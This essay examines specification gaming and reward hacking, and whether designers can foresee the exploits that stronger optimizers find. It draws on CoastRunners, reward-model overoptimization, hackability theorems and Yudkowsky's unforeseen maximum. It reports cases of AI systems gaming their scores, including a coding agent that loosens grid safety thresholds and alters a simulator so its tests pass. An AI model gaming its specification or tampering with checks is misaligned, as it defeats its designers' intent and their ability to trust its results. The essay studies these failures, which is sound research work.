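# Why growing optimization power outruns designers' ability to foresee exploits

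## What it means for a designer to foresee an exploit

AI designers can seldom write down every step they want a system to take, so they write a way of scoring the results, and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well. Sometimes it finds behaviour that scores very well but that nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. When a case becomes public, people tend to ask whether the designers should have foreseen it. The answer affects how much blame the designers deserve, and it may depend on how strong the search was.

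### The boat that did not finish the race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the video game CoastRunners. Players steer a boat round a course, and most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Clark and Amodei wrote that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

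The trained system found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, but its score still averaged 20 percent above that of human players. Completing the course in the normal way could not have earned as high a score.

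That story illustrates most of the terms used in this subject. The *specification* is whatever sets the system's score. Here it was the game's points, but elsewhere it might be a suite of software tests or a written objective. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in every situation it may meet, so the boat's policy covers every position on the water and every state of the targets. The *optimizer* is the procedure that searches for high-scoring policies. Its *optimization power* is how far it can push the score, measured by the rarity of the policies it can find. Racing to the finish was the *intended solution*, the kind of policy OpenAI had in mind when it chose the score. Circling in the lagoon was an *exploit*, a policy that scores well on the specification without achieving what the designer wanted.

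The designer here is whoever chooses what sets the system's score. The points came with the game, but OpenAI decided to treat them as a measure of racing skill, and that is the decision to examine.

Nothing in the learning procedure had broken. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that drew on a collection of about 60 such cases, attributes the fault to the specification rather than the algorithm. It also points out that surprise alone does not make something an exploit. Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, surprised human experts and helped decide the game, but the surprise was welcome because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win. Foresight is therefore awkward to demand of designers, who run an optimizer largely to find solutions they would not have thought of and would have little need for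 the search if they could list every policy in advance.

### Foreseeing the instance and foreseeing the kind

OpenAI did not foresee the boat's behaviour in the lagoon, which Clark and Amodei called unexpected in their post. Whether a careful designer should have foreseen it is a separate question, and it depends on what care requires. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, suggest that this care might consist of asking, before using a system, what its objective is and what perverse behaviour that objective could reward. A designer who never asked may be sincerely surprised by an exploit and still be at fault.

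Whether an exploit was foreseeable depends on how specific the prediction has to be. An exploit is *foreseeable in instance* if a careful designer could have described this particular exploit beforehand. It is *foreseeable in kind* if a careful designer could have known that some exploit of this sort was likely, without knowing which.

To predict the lagoon exploit, someone would have had to notice that the targets reappear after a hit, that three of them lie within reach of one circle, that a boat can time its laps to their return, and that circling scores more than finishing the race, even with the fires and collisions. Anyone could have opened the game and looked for these facts, but they would have had to think of looking for them together, and the last one requires a calculation or a trial run. This particular exploit therefore seems hard to foresee, though not impossible.

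This kind of exploit had already been described in print when OpenAI published its post about the boat. Six months earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had listed "avoiding reward hacking" among five practical research problems. Amodei was first author of that paper and also co-wrote the post. Even earlier, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had worked with a simulated bicycle that at one stage drove in circles because circling earned reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quoted that episode in a University of Toronto course presentation dated less than four weeks before OpenAI's post.

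The bicycle's trouble came from reward shaping, the practice of rewarding a system for partial progress so that it learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a general diagnosis in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, tracing some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that do not derive from a potential function. Such a function gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), something like a height. For a step from *s* to *s′*, the designer adds a bonus of γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the factor by which the system discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the climbs and descents cancel on any trip that ends where it began, so the system gains no total bonus by going in circles. Bonuses of this form also leave the best policies for the original task unchanged.

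The CoastRunners points fail this test. After a lap of the lagoon, the boat is back where it started and the targets have reappeared, but the score is higher. Krakovna and colleagues therefore class the boat as a case of badly designed shaping. A designer who knew the 1999 result could have asked whether any given points system contains a loop that raises the score, without having seen the lagoon.

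So the boat gets different verdicts depending on the question. The philosopher Daniel Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, crosses the same two distinctions to get four possible conditions for blaming someone for a consequence. Applied to the boat, they come out like this:

| | This particular exploit | Some exploit of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Did the designers foresee it? | No. They assumed the score would track finishing. | In general terms, yes. Amodei had co-written a paper that named the problem. |
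| Could a careful designer have foreseen it? | Doubtful. It took several facts about one lagoon, put together. | Yes. Researchers had known about circling for reward since 1998. |

### Why foreseeability matters to blame

We usually excuse people for what they could not have anticipated. Philosophers call the principle behind this the epistemic condition on moral responsibility, which is separate from the condition about control. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be to blame. But if he made that mistake because he threw away the operating booklet unread or walked past a warning sign, most philosophers think his ignorance does not excuse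 him, because it was his own fault.

*The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) states the excuse this way: "I didn't, and couldn't have been expected to, know that it would happen." To use it, a designer must show both that they didn't know and that they couldn't have been expected to know. Showing that nobody at the company thought of the lagoon establishes only that they didn't know.

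Philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some hold that John must have believed that Mary might break her arm, others only that someone might get hurt. Fischer and Tognazzini argue for the looser requirement using a case from the philosopher Manuel Vargas. Jeff, at 15, sets out to make himself a jerk because he thinks it will attract girls. It works, and he stays that way. Decades later he has to lay off some long-serving employees and does it cruelly. At 15 he could not have foreseen firing those people on that day, and probably not firing anyone. He could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly, and Fischer and Tognazzini think this is all the foresight that blame requires. They say the same of someone who gets drunk without knowing exactly what will follow.

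If they are right, foreseeing a kind of failure can support blame for a particular instance of it. But if the kind is described loosely enough ("something will go wrong"), every failure is foreseeable. Witt and Savige (2023), in *Foreseeability Conventions*, report that critics of the legal standard have made this complaint for a century. Two cases that Miller discusses help to set a limit on how broad the kind may be. In one, a doctor gives a patient a medicine without checking the records, knowing that records often list allergies, and the patient turns out to be fatally allergic. In the other, a secretary reads a spy novel when she should be surveying her colleagues' blood types for her boss's daughter's science project, and a colleague bleeds to death because the paramedics do not know his type. Miller blames the doctor for the harm but not the secretary. The doctor could not have named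 the allergy, but he knew what sort of danger the records were meant to reveal. A designer who skips a check for loops that yield repeated reward looks more like the doctor, while one who is caught out by something unconnected to any known way of failing looks more like the secretary.

Miller also raises a difficulty for anyone who relies on foreseeability. A person can take every reasonable step and still miss something they could have foreseen. Their ignorance is then blameless, and if blameless ignorance excuses, they should be excused even though the outcome was foreseeable. Miller concludes that people who think blameless ignorance excuses should require actual foresight. An alternative is to judge people by the steps they took. The philosopher Gideon Rosen, whom Miller discusses, holds that we have no direct duty to know things, only duties to do what tends to produce knowledge, such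 as seeking advice or paying attention to the situation. Designers would then have to inspect the specification and run trials before anything depends on the result. By that standard OpenAI did rather well in the boat episode, since the run was itself an experiment in a harmless setting and the company published what went wrong.

### Hindsight bias

Anyone who calls an exploit foreseeable already knows what it was, and knowing an outcome tends to make it look more predictable than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic demonstration is Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave students a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended, and four other groups were each told that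 a different outcome was the true one. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons across events and groups, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Asking students to answer as if they did not know the ending hardly reduced the effect. They made much the same mistake when they had to guess what uninformed students had answered, which is close to what a critic of OpenAI has to do.

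Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of only 0.12. Experiments with other designs have also found the bias. In one that bears directly on blame, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford undergraduates considered whether a city should pay a bridge operator through the winter to guard against floods. Some heard the evidence as a planning hearing before the winter, others as a trial after a flood. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24 percent of the planners wanted the operator,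 while 56.9 percent of the jurors thought the city should have hired one. Warning some of the jurors about hindsight made no significant difference. The bias is probably real, but its size in a case like the boat is unknown.

The lagoon exploit looks obvious now. Teachers still use it, as in Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), and their students learn the trick along with the game. The natural safeguard against hindsight is to rely on what people wrote before the event, such as the papers of 1998, 1999 and June 2016, but this protects only partially. The ending that Fischhoff's students read also affected which facts in the description they considered relevant. Similarly, anyone who picks out the bicycle paper today, from everything researchers had published by 2016, already knows about the boat.

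People who accept these distinctions can still disagree about how much to blame designers as optimizers get stronger. One position is that blame based on foreseeability weakens, because a stronger optimizer searches far more options than any designer can consider. A second is that more capable systems can work out what the designer meant, and so can avoid unintended solutions the designer never thought of. A third is that designers remain responsible however strong the search becomes, because they can foresee the kind of failure even when they can't foresee the specific instance.

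## The argument that stronger search outruns any designer's list

A designer could check ten options before a program tries them, but not ten million, so it seems harsh to blame the designer for missing what the program found in a search that large. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) applies this idea to legal liability. People short of time tend to settle for a good enough solution, while a computer can search far more possibilities in the same time, without human preconceptions about where to look. One of Scherer's examples is C-Path, a machine learning program for cancer pathology. Pathologists suspected that the tissue around a tumour might help predict how breast cancer patients would fare, but C-Path found that it was a better guide than the cancer cells themselves. A solution may therefore be unforeseeable even to the system's designer. Scherer warned that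 victims might get no compensation if courts excused designers on that ground.

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Before choosing a specification, the designer considers a limited set of options.
2. The optimizer searches a larger set, which grows as the system becomes more capable.
3. Some options that the designer never considered score higher than the intended solution and are worse.
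4. A strong enough optimizer finds one of them.
5. Nobody is to blame for what they could not have foreseen.

So if designers could not have foreseen the options missing from their lists, exploits become less their fault as optimizers get stronger. This assumption usually goes unstated.

Krakovna and colleagues accepted similar claims about search in 2020 but concluded that researchers' ability to specify tasks has to keep up with their systems' ability to find new solutions. They argued that even a slight mistake in a specification may let a very good algorithm find an intricate unintended solution, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm simply flipped the block over. A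 better specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom one and the two blocks to line up, but designers can easily forget one such condition.

### Yudkowsky's "unforeseen maximum"

The claims about search have a semi-formal version in Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote this entry and several related ones for Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. Let *U* be the criterion that a programmer gives an AI, and *V* the programmer's own standard of what is good. Write π for a policy and E[*U* | π] for the score to expect if the AI follows it. The programmer thinks about a set of policies Π_N, and the AI searches a set Π_M. The trouble Yudkowsky has in mind arises when three conditions hold together:

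- argmax of E[*U* | π] over Π_N = π₁. Among the policies the programmer considered, π₁ has the highest expected score.
- argmax of E[*U* | π] over Π_M = π₀. Among the policies the AI can reach, which include π₁, a different one has the highest expected score.
- E[*V* | π₀] ≪ E[*V* | π₁]. By the programmer's own standard, π₀ is much worse than π₁.

The programmer sees that π₁ is good, expects the AI to choose it, and concludes that building the AI is a good idea. In the boat race, π₁ is racing to the finish and π₀ is circling in the lagoon.

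Yudkowsky's own example comes from a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Jürgen Schmidhuber, of IDSIA, proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI would be to keep improving its compression of the data from its senses. Discovering a regularity makes it possible to describe the same data more briefly, so Schmidhuber expected this goal to motivate science and art. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would do better by building devices that encrypt long, regular strings of 1s and 0s and later reveal the key. The strings look random and hardly compress until the key is revealed, when the AI can compress them to almost nothing. It can keep repeating this with new strings. In this example, doing science is π₁ and building the encryption devices is π₀.

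Nobody built this AI, so the example shows only that the three conditions can plausibly hold together. It also counts against the excuse, because Schmidhuber had not thought of the encryption device but an audience member did before the session ended. Blame depends on what a careful person could have considered, and that may be much more than Π_N, which records what one person happened to consider.

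In Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, Yudkowsky guesses at why designers overlook π₀. One guess is that people search mainly among options they would be happy with. Someone trying to open a stuck jar does not think of dynamite. Someone who wants an AI to produce smiles thinks of making people happy, and does not realize that the AI could score far higher by turning everything in reach into microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky admits that this explanation seems to prove too much, since chess players do look for the moves they would least like their opponent to make. Perhaps they do it by deliberately taking the opponent's side, which people may not do when they imagine a machine they feel friendly towards. He also suspects that people simply stop once they have shown that π₁ raises the score, although they need to show that nothing else raises it more.

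These are guesses based on a handful of proposals, not experiments. Even if they are right, they help the designer less than one might expect. Yudkowsky says that people who miss the weird option often seem not to have searched at all. Their ignorance is then like John's would be if he had thrown away the treadmill booklet without reading it.

Yudkowsky also claims that when designers patch an exploit, a similar one replaces it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it grows more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty. It switches to cocaine. They penalize every listed drug, and it begins to look for an unlisted one. After further patches, it plans to pay humans to hand out heroin, and later plans an advertising campaign. Each penalty removes the best option so far, and the next best is often very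 similar. Yudkowsky says something similar happens when lawmakers ban a profitable practice and businesses move to whatever barely complies.

This requires a domain too complex for anyone to describe every option similar to a bad one. In noughts and crosses, a designer could forbid the centre square and check that no other square works almost the same way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the entry, agreed with most of it but took it as a reason to stop designing systems that maximize an explicit objective with some exclusions. He doubted that sensible people would build advanced AI that way. The story also weakens the excuse, since programmers writing their fifth patch have already had four warnings.

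### How much a search can cover

The premise that designers consider only a limited set of options holds even for toy problems. Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 25 squares and can go in one of four directions from each. If a policy assigns one direction to each square, there are 4²⁵ possible policies, or about 10¹⁵. A designer who inspected one per second would need some 36 million years to see them all. For a grid of 36 squares, there are nearly 5 × 10²¹.

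But the count overstates how little the designer knows. Many of these policies differ only in squares that the robot never enters. A single argument can also cover a huge number of policies at once, as the 1999 result about potential functions does for every policy that goes round in circles. For a grid this small, standard algorithms can compute the best-scoring policy without checking the others one by one. The space is too large for any list of options to be complete, but its size doesn't determine how much a designer can know about the unlisted options.

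Simple arithmetic also supports the premise that a strong optimizer will find an exploit. If an exploit has probability *p* of turning up in each independent sample, it has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of turning up at least once in *n* samples. When *p* is one in a million, this is 0.1 percent for a thousand samples, 63 percent for a million and over 99.99 percent for ten million.

A designer who tests a thousand samples would almost certainly see nothing wrong, and users who then draw ten million would almost certainly encounter the exploit. This is perhaps the best case for the excuse, because the designer did test the system and found no problem. Still, the designer could use the formula before the test as well as after it. A thousand clean samples give reasonable confidence only that the exploit rate is below about 0.3 percent, which could still mean up to about 30,000 exploits in ten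 million samples.

Blind sampling can still miss a rare exploit. If only one of the 4²⁵ policies on the grid were an exploit, ten million random draws would have about one chance in a hundred million of hitting it. Reinforcement learning can do much better because it builds on partial success. The boat earned points for every target it hit, so even clumsy circling scored something, and training could improve on it. An exploit whose early steps earn nothing is much harder to reach. Whether a search finds an exploit therefore depends on whether its early steps earn reward, as well as on how many options the search covers.

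Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a common scale for such searches. It uses the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the optimizer achieved. The score, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction, so each extra bit means the fraction is half as large. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a small example in which someone gets the second best of eight outcomes and scores 2 bits, because two of the eight rank at least that high. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits, and the single best of the 4²⁵ grid policies, if there is only one, scores 50.

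The scale depends on what counts as a random try, and *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the definition leaves this vague. For a language model, the natural starting point is what the model would have written before optimization. The measure therefore varies by model, and the same exploit may be 20 bits away for one model and 5 bits away for another that already tends to behave that way.

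One simple way to optimize a language model is *best-of-n* sampling: draw *n* answers, score them all and keep the best. Researchers measure how far this moves the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the optimized system is to give it than the original was, and then averages over the optimized system's answers. Suppose an answer scores higher than a fraction *u* of what the original model produces. For it to win, the other *n* − 1 samples must all score lower, so selection makes it *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

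KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With natural logarithms the answer is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Here is how it compares with the chance of meeting a one-in-a-million exploit:

| Samples drawn | Chance that the exploit turns up | Best-of-n divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) |
| 60,000 | 5.8% | 10.0 nats (14.4 bits) |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 12.8 nats (18.5 bits) |
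| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 15.1 nats (21.8 bits) |

The formula assumes that samples never tie. In general it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives another bound from the probability that the original model gave each answer. If a model already gives the top-scoring answer half the time, drawing more samples can move it at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Search of this kind strengthens slowly, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n* and a tenfold increase in computing adds just 2.3 nats.

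### Whether the unlisted options score higher and are worse

This arithmetic does not show that the options outside the designer's list include bad ones with high scores. They might all score lower than the intended solution, or some might score higher and be better, like AlphaGo's Move 37. The argument depends most on the premise that some high-scoring options are bad, and the size of the space supports that premise less than it supports the others.

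The argument sometimes fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a specification whose score for a policy, *G_S*, never differs from the policy's real value, *G_H*, by more than ε. Let π_S be the policy with the best score and π_H the one that is really best. The real value of π_S is at least its score minus ε. Because π_S has the best score, it scores at least as high as π_H, and the score of π_H is at least its real value minus ε. So however strong the search, the designer loses at most 2ε. But the bound must hold for every policy the system could follow, and an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger on the policies that optimization reaches.

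Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out the problem altogether. They compare a true reward, which the designer cares about, with a proxy, which the system optimizes. If *J*(π) is the total reward that a policy can expect, with later rewards discounted, the two rewards are *hackable* when some pair of policies satisfies

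*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other. A single such pair is enough.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe. The robot has eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms, and this proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it sometimes ranks them as equal.

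The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 1 to 0.9, but the second is worth more to the owner, 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

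The reasoning is simplest for a system that may toss a coin at the start and then stick to one of two plans. If the true reward and the proxy never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. Mixing these in different proportions gives a scale from worst to best. Any other policy matches some point on that scale according to the true reward, and some point according to the proxy. If the points differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy by one reward and worse by the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore place each policy at the same point under both rewards, so both rank policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose afresh at each step. It still holds when considering only policies close to the best, or only policies that are nearly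 deterministic.

For finite sets of policies, they prove nearly the opposite. As long as the set contains at least two policies that behave differently, there is always a safe proxy that distinguishes between some policies and does not merely copy the true ranking. This result covers the 4²⁵ policies on the grid. A proxy is therefore unsafe in this sense because of the room for arbitrarily fine adjustments between options, not because of the number of options. The proof is of little practical use to a designer, however, because it starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies tie, and a designer who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy.

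The negative theorem shows that an imperfect specification gets some rankings wrong, but not that exploits are inevitable. The definition counts a wrong ranking even if the loss is tiny or no search would ever find the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The argument about blame needs the specification to go badly wrong at the top of the ranking, where a strong optimizer ends up.

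### What happened when researchers increased the search

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how search affects the true score. Developers often train language models against a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold score. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

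The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level when *d* is twice as large, which takes four times the divergence. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), and used far more divergence than best-of-n to get comparable results. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Larger proxies stood up to more optimization, and more training data gave better gold scores.

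The reason the true score falls matters for the argument. Suppose the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for luck, so the true score rises by only a fraction of the proxy's gain. That fraction is the variance of the true score divided by the sum of the two variances, so if the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. In this case, more search never does harm. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's errors on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Whether unlisted options are worse thus depends on whether the specification's errors are simple noise, which is fairly harmless, or grow as the options become less familiar.

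The experiment also complicates the claim that the searched set grows with capability. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started from a better score and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The amount of exploitation depended on how hard the researchers optimized against the score, not on the size of the model. However, they tested only two sizes, and neither model was capable of actively manipulating a proxy. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could, so exploit rates measured on today's far stronger systems are better evidence on this point.

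More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They found that with *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K* nats, the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. They derived this from a simplified model in which the values of different answers are independent and normally distributed. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

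Once *K* passes log *M*, further search brings no more benefit and risks making things worse. Best-of-n uses about log *n* − 1 nats, so a designer who wants to search ten times as many answers needs roughly ten times as many comparisons. In this setting at least, keeping specification in pace with search has a definite meaning, and a designer can do it without listing any exploits. However, doubling *K* requires squaring the number of comparisons.

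Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They write that a designer can patch any such failure once somebody has identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

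Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to be safe:

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. *D* is large when maximizing an arbitrary objective usually gives a result far below the level the designer regards as safe. More exactly, *D* is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one weighted by the safety threshold and the other by the average true reward from the best arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation.

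How alarming this is depends on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 0.01 for the other coin and a *p* of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues argue for much more extreme values. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to describe millions or billions of them because any particular one may prove unattainable.

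The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This assumption is the one most open to challenge, because someone who knows that blackouts are bad knows something about an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which similar outcomes share a value. They reply that if similar outcomes are also about equally attainable, grouping them leaves the factor 1/*p* as large as before. This does not fully answer the objection, because the groups are still assumed to be independent of one another, and human knowledge of what is bad does not divide into independent groups. Their result makes a good case that a fixed objective can fail under very strong optimization even when most random behaviour is harmless, but it does not establish how many real specifications meet its conditions.

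### From an incomplete list to an excuse

The remaining step is from "the designer could not list this option" to "the designer could not have foreseen it", and chess gives a reason to doubt it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well by copying it. People who build a superhuman chess program therefore cannot predict its exact moves unaided. They can still know quite well how the game will end, and the stronger the program gets, the surer they can be that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this as becoming less confident about a system's exact actions and more confident about their final result.

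The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because in chess the specification matches the intention. The designers want the program to win, and it searches for ways to win. With the boat, the same reasoning would have let a designer confidently predict a high score, but not whether the boat would finish the race. To predict trouble as well as a high score, a designer also needs some reason to think that the specification is wrong somewhere the optimizer can reach.

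Designers often have such a reason. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict the gold score for up to 60,000. They didn't need to identify any answer that the proxy would overrate. Yudkowsky calls unforeseen maxima a *foreseeable* difficulty, and he wrote about them so that designers would expect them, not to give designers an excuse.

The premise about blame therefore supports different conclusions depending on what the designer "could not have foreseen". If it means this particular exploit, the claims about search support the excuse, and support it more as search gets stronger. But the premise about blame is then doubtful, as Miller's case of the doctor and the unchecked records suggests. If it means that some exploit or other was likely, the premise is much more plausible, but the claims about search count against the excuse.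 If a specification has serious errors within the search's reach, stronger search makes it easier to predict that some exploit will appear, even though it makes it harder to predict which one. Whether this general foresight is enough to keep designers answerable is a separate dispute.

The argument shows that it is unreasonable to blame the designers of a strong optimizer for failing to list the particular exploit it found, and that this becomes more unreasonable as the search grows stronger. Designers can still be blamed for choices they made knowingly: what to score, how hard to search, how much to test, and what the system could affect if the score turned out to be wrong. Scherer similarly notes that designers may have intended the capacity to produce unforeseen actions, even when they did not foresee a particular one. They could also have chosen to limit the search, and Marklund and colleagues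 prove that, under mild conditions, a suitably limited optimizer can do some good even with a proxy that contains little information.

The excuse that designers could not have foreseen an exploit is strongest when they had good evidence that their specification was nearly right for every policy the search could reach, and that evidence could not have revealed the flaw. It is much weaker when they found no exploits in a thousand samples and then let users draw ten million.

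## The argument that more capable systems can work out what the designer meant

A more capable system usually knows more about people, which the argument from search leaves out by treating capability only as the power to reach more policies. Someone who asks an assistant to clear a desk does not expect to find the papers in the bin, and a competent assistant knows that without a list of forbidden methods. A system that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing may know it too. It could guess that OpenAI wanted the boat to race, although nobody had mentioned lagoons, and so reject the lagoon exploit and many others that no designer had considered. If so, capability would help close the gap between the options designers consider and those the system searches, and designers would need less foresight as their systems improved.

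For a more capable system to do what its designer meant, it has to represent the designer's intent accurately, its training has to make that intent govern what it does, and the intent has to keep governing when the specification rewards something else more. Employees can fail at each of these separately. One misunderstands the job, another understands it but doesn't care, and a third does it well until a bonus depends on a number that is easy to fake.

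### Loosemore and Bensinger on misread goals

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, defended the boldest version of the optimistic view. The title refers to a scenario in which programmers tell a superintelligent AI to maximize human happiness, and it puts everyone on a drip that keeps them blissful. Loosemore considered this incoherent because the AI would have to be clever enough to overcome all human resistance, yet believe that benevolence could involve forcing people into something they violently oppose. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2006 to Yudkowsky's story about an AI that fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard thought an AI able to do that could surely tell a smiley face from a human one.

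Loosemore suggested that part of the program could compare the AI's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called such checking an extremely good idea, but he worried that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that had to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first. Finding a more efficient way to reach a goal doesn't remove a system's other constraints.

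Loosemore traced the nanny scenario to an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which holds that once the AI reaches a conclusion, no evidence can make it doubt its own reasoning. But he argued that a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. When the programmers point out that the dopamine drip is obviously a design error, the scenario works only if the AI replies "I don't care." Loosemore thought no intelligent system could tolerate that contradiction. He expected it to redesign itself as a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many elements settle into whatever state best satisfies many weak constraints, so that no single faulty goal statement can control the system. He counted the roughly seven billion people then alive as existing systems of this kind. A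 longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, claimed only that the redesigned system would "(probably)" be safer.

The contradiction depends on how the system uses the specification. If the AI treats "maximize human happiness" as a request, misreading it is a mistake by the AI's own standard, and knowing that it makes mistakes gives it a reason to ask. If the AI simply maximizes a number, learning that the programmers would have preferred a different number reveals no error in its calculations. The boat's policy contained no belief about OpenAI's wishes that more intelligence could have corrected. Training strengthened behaviour according to the points it scored, without giving the policy a request to interpret.

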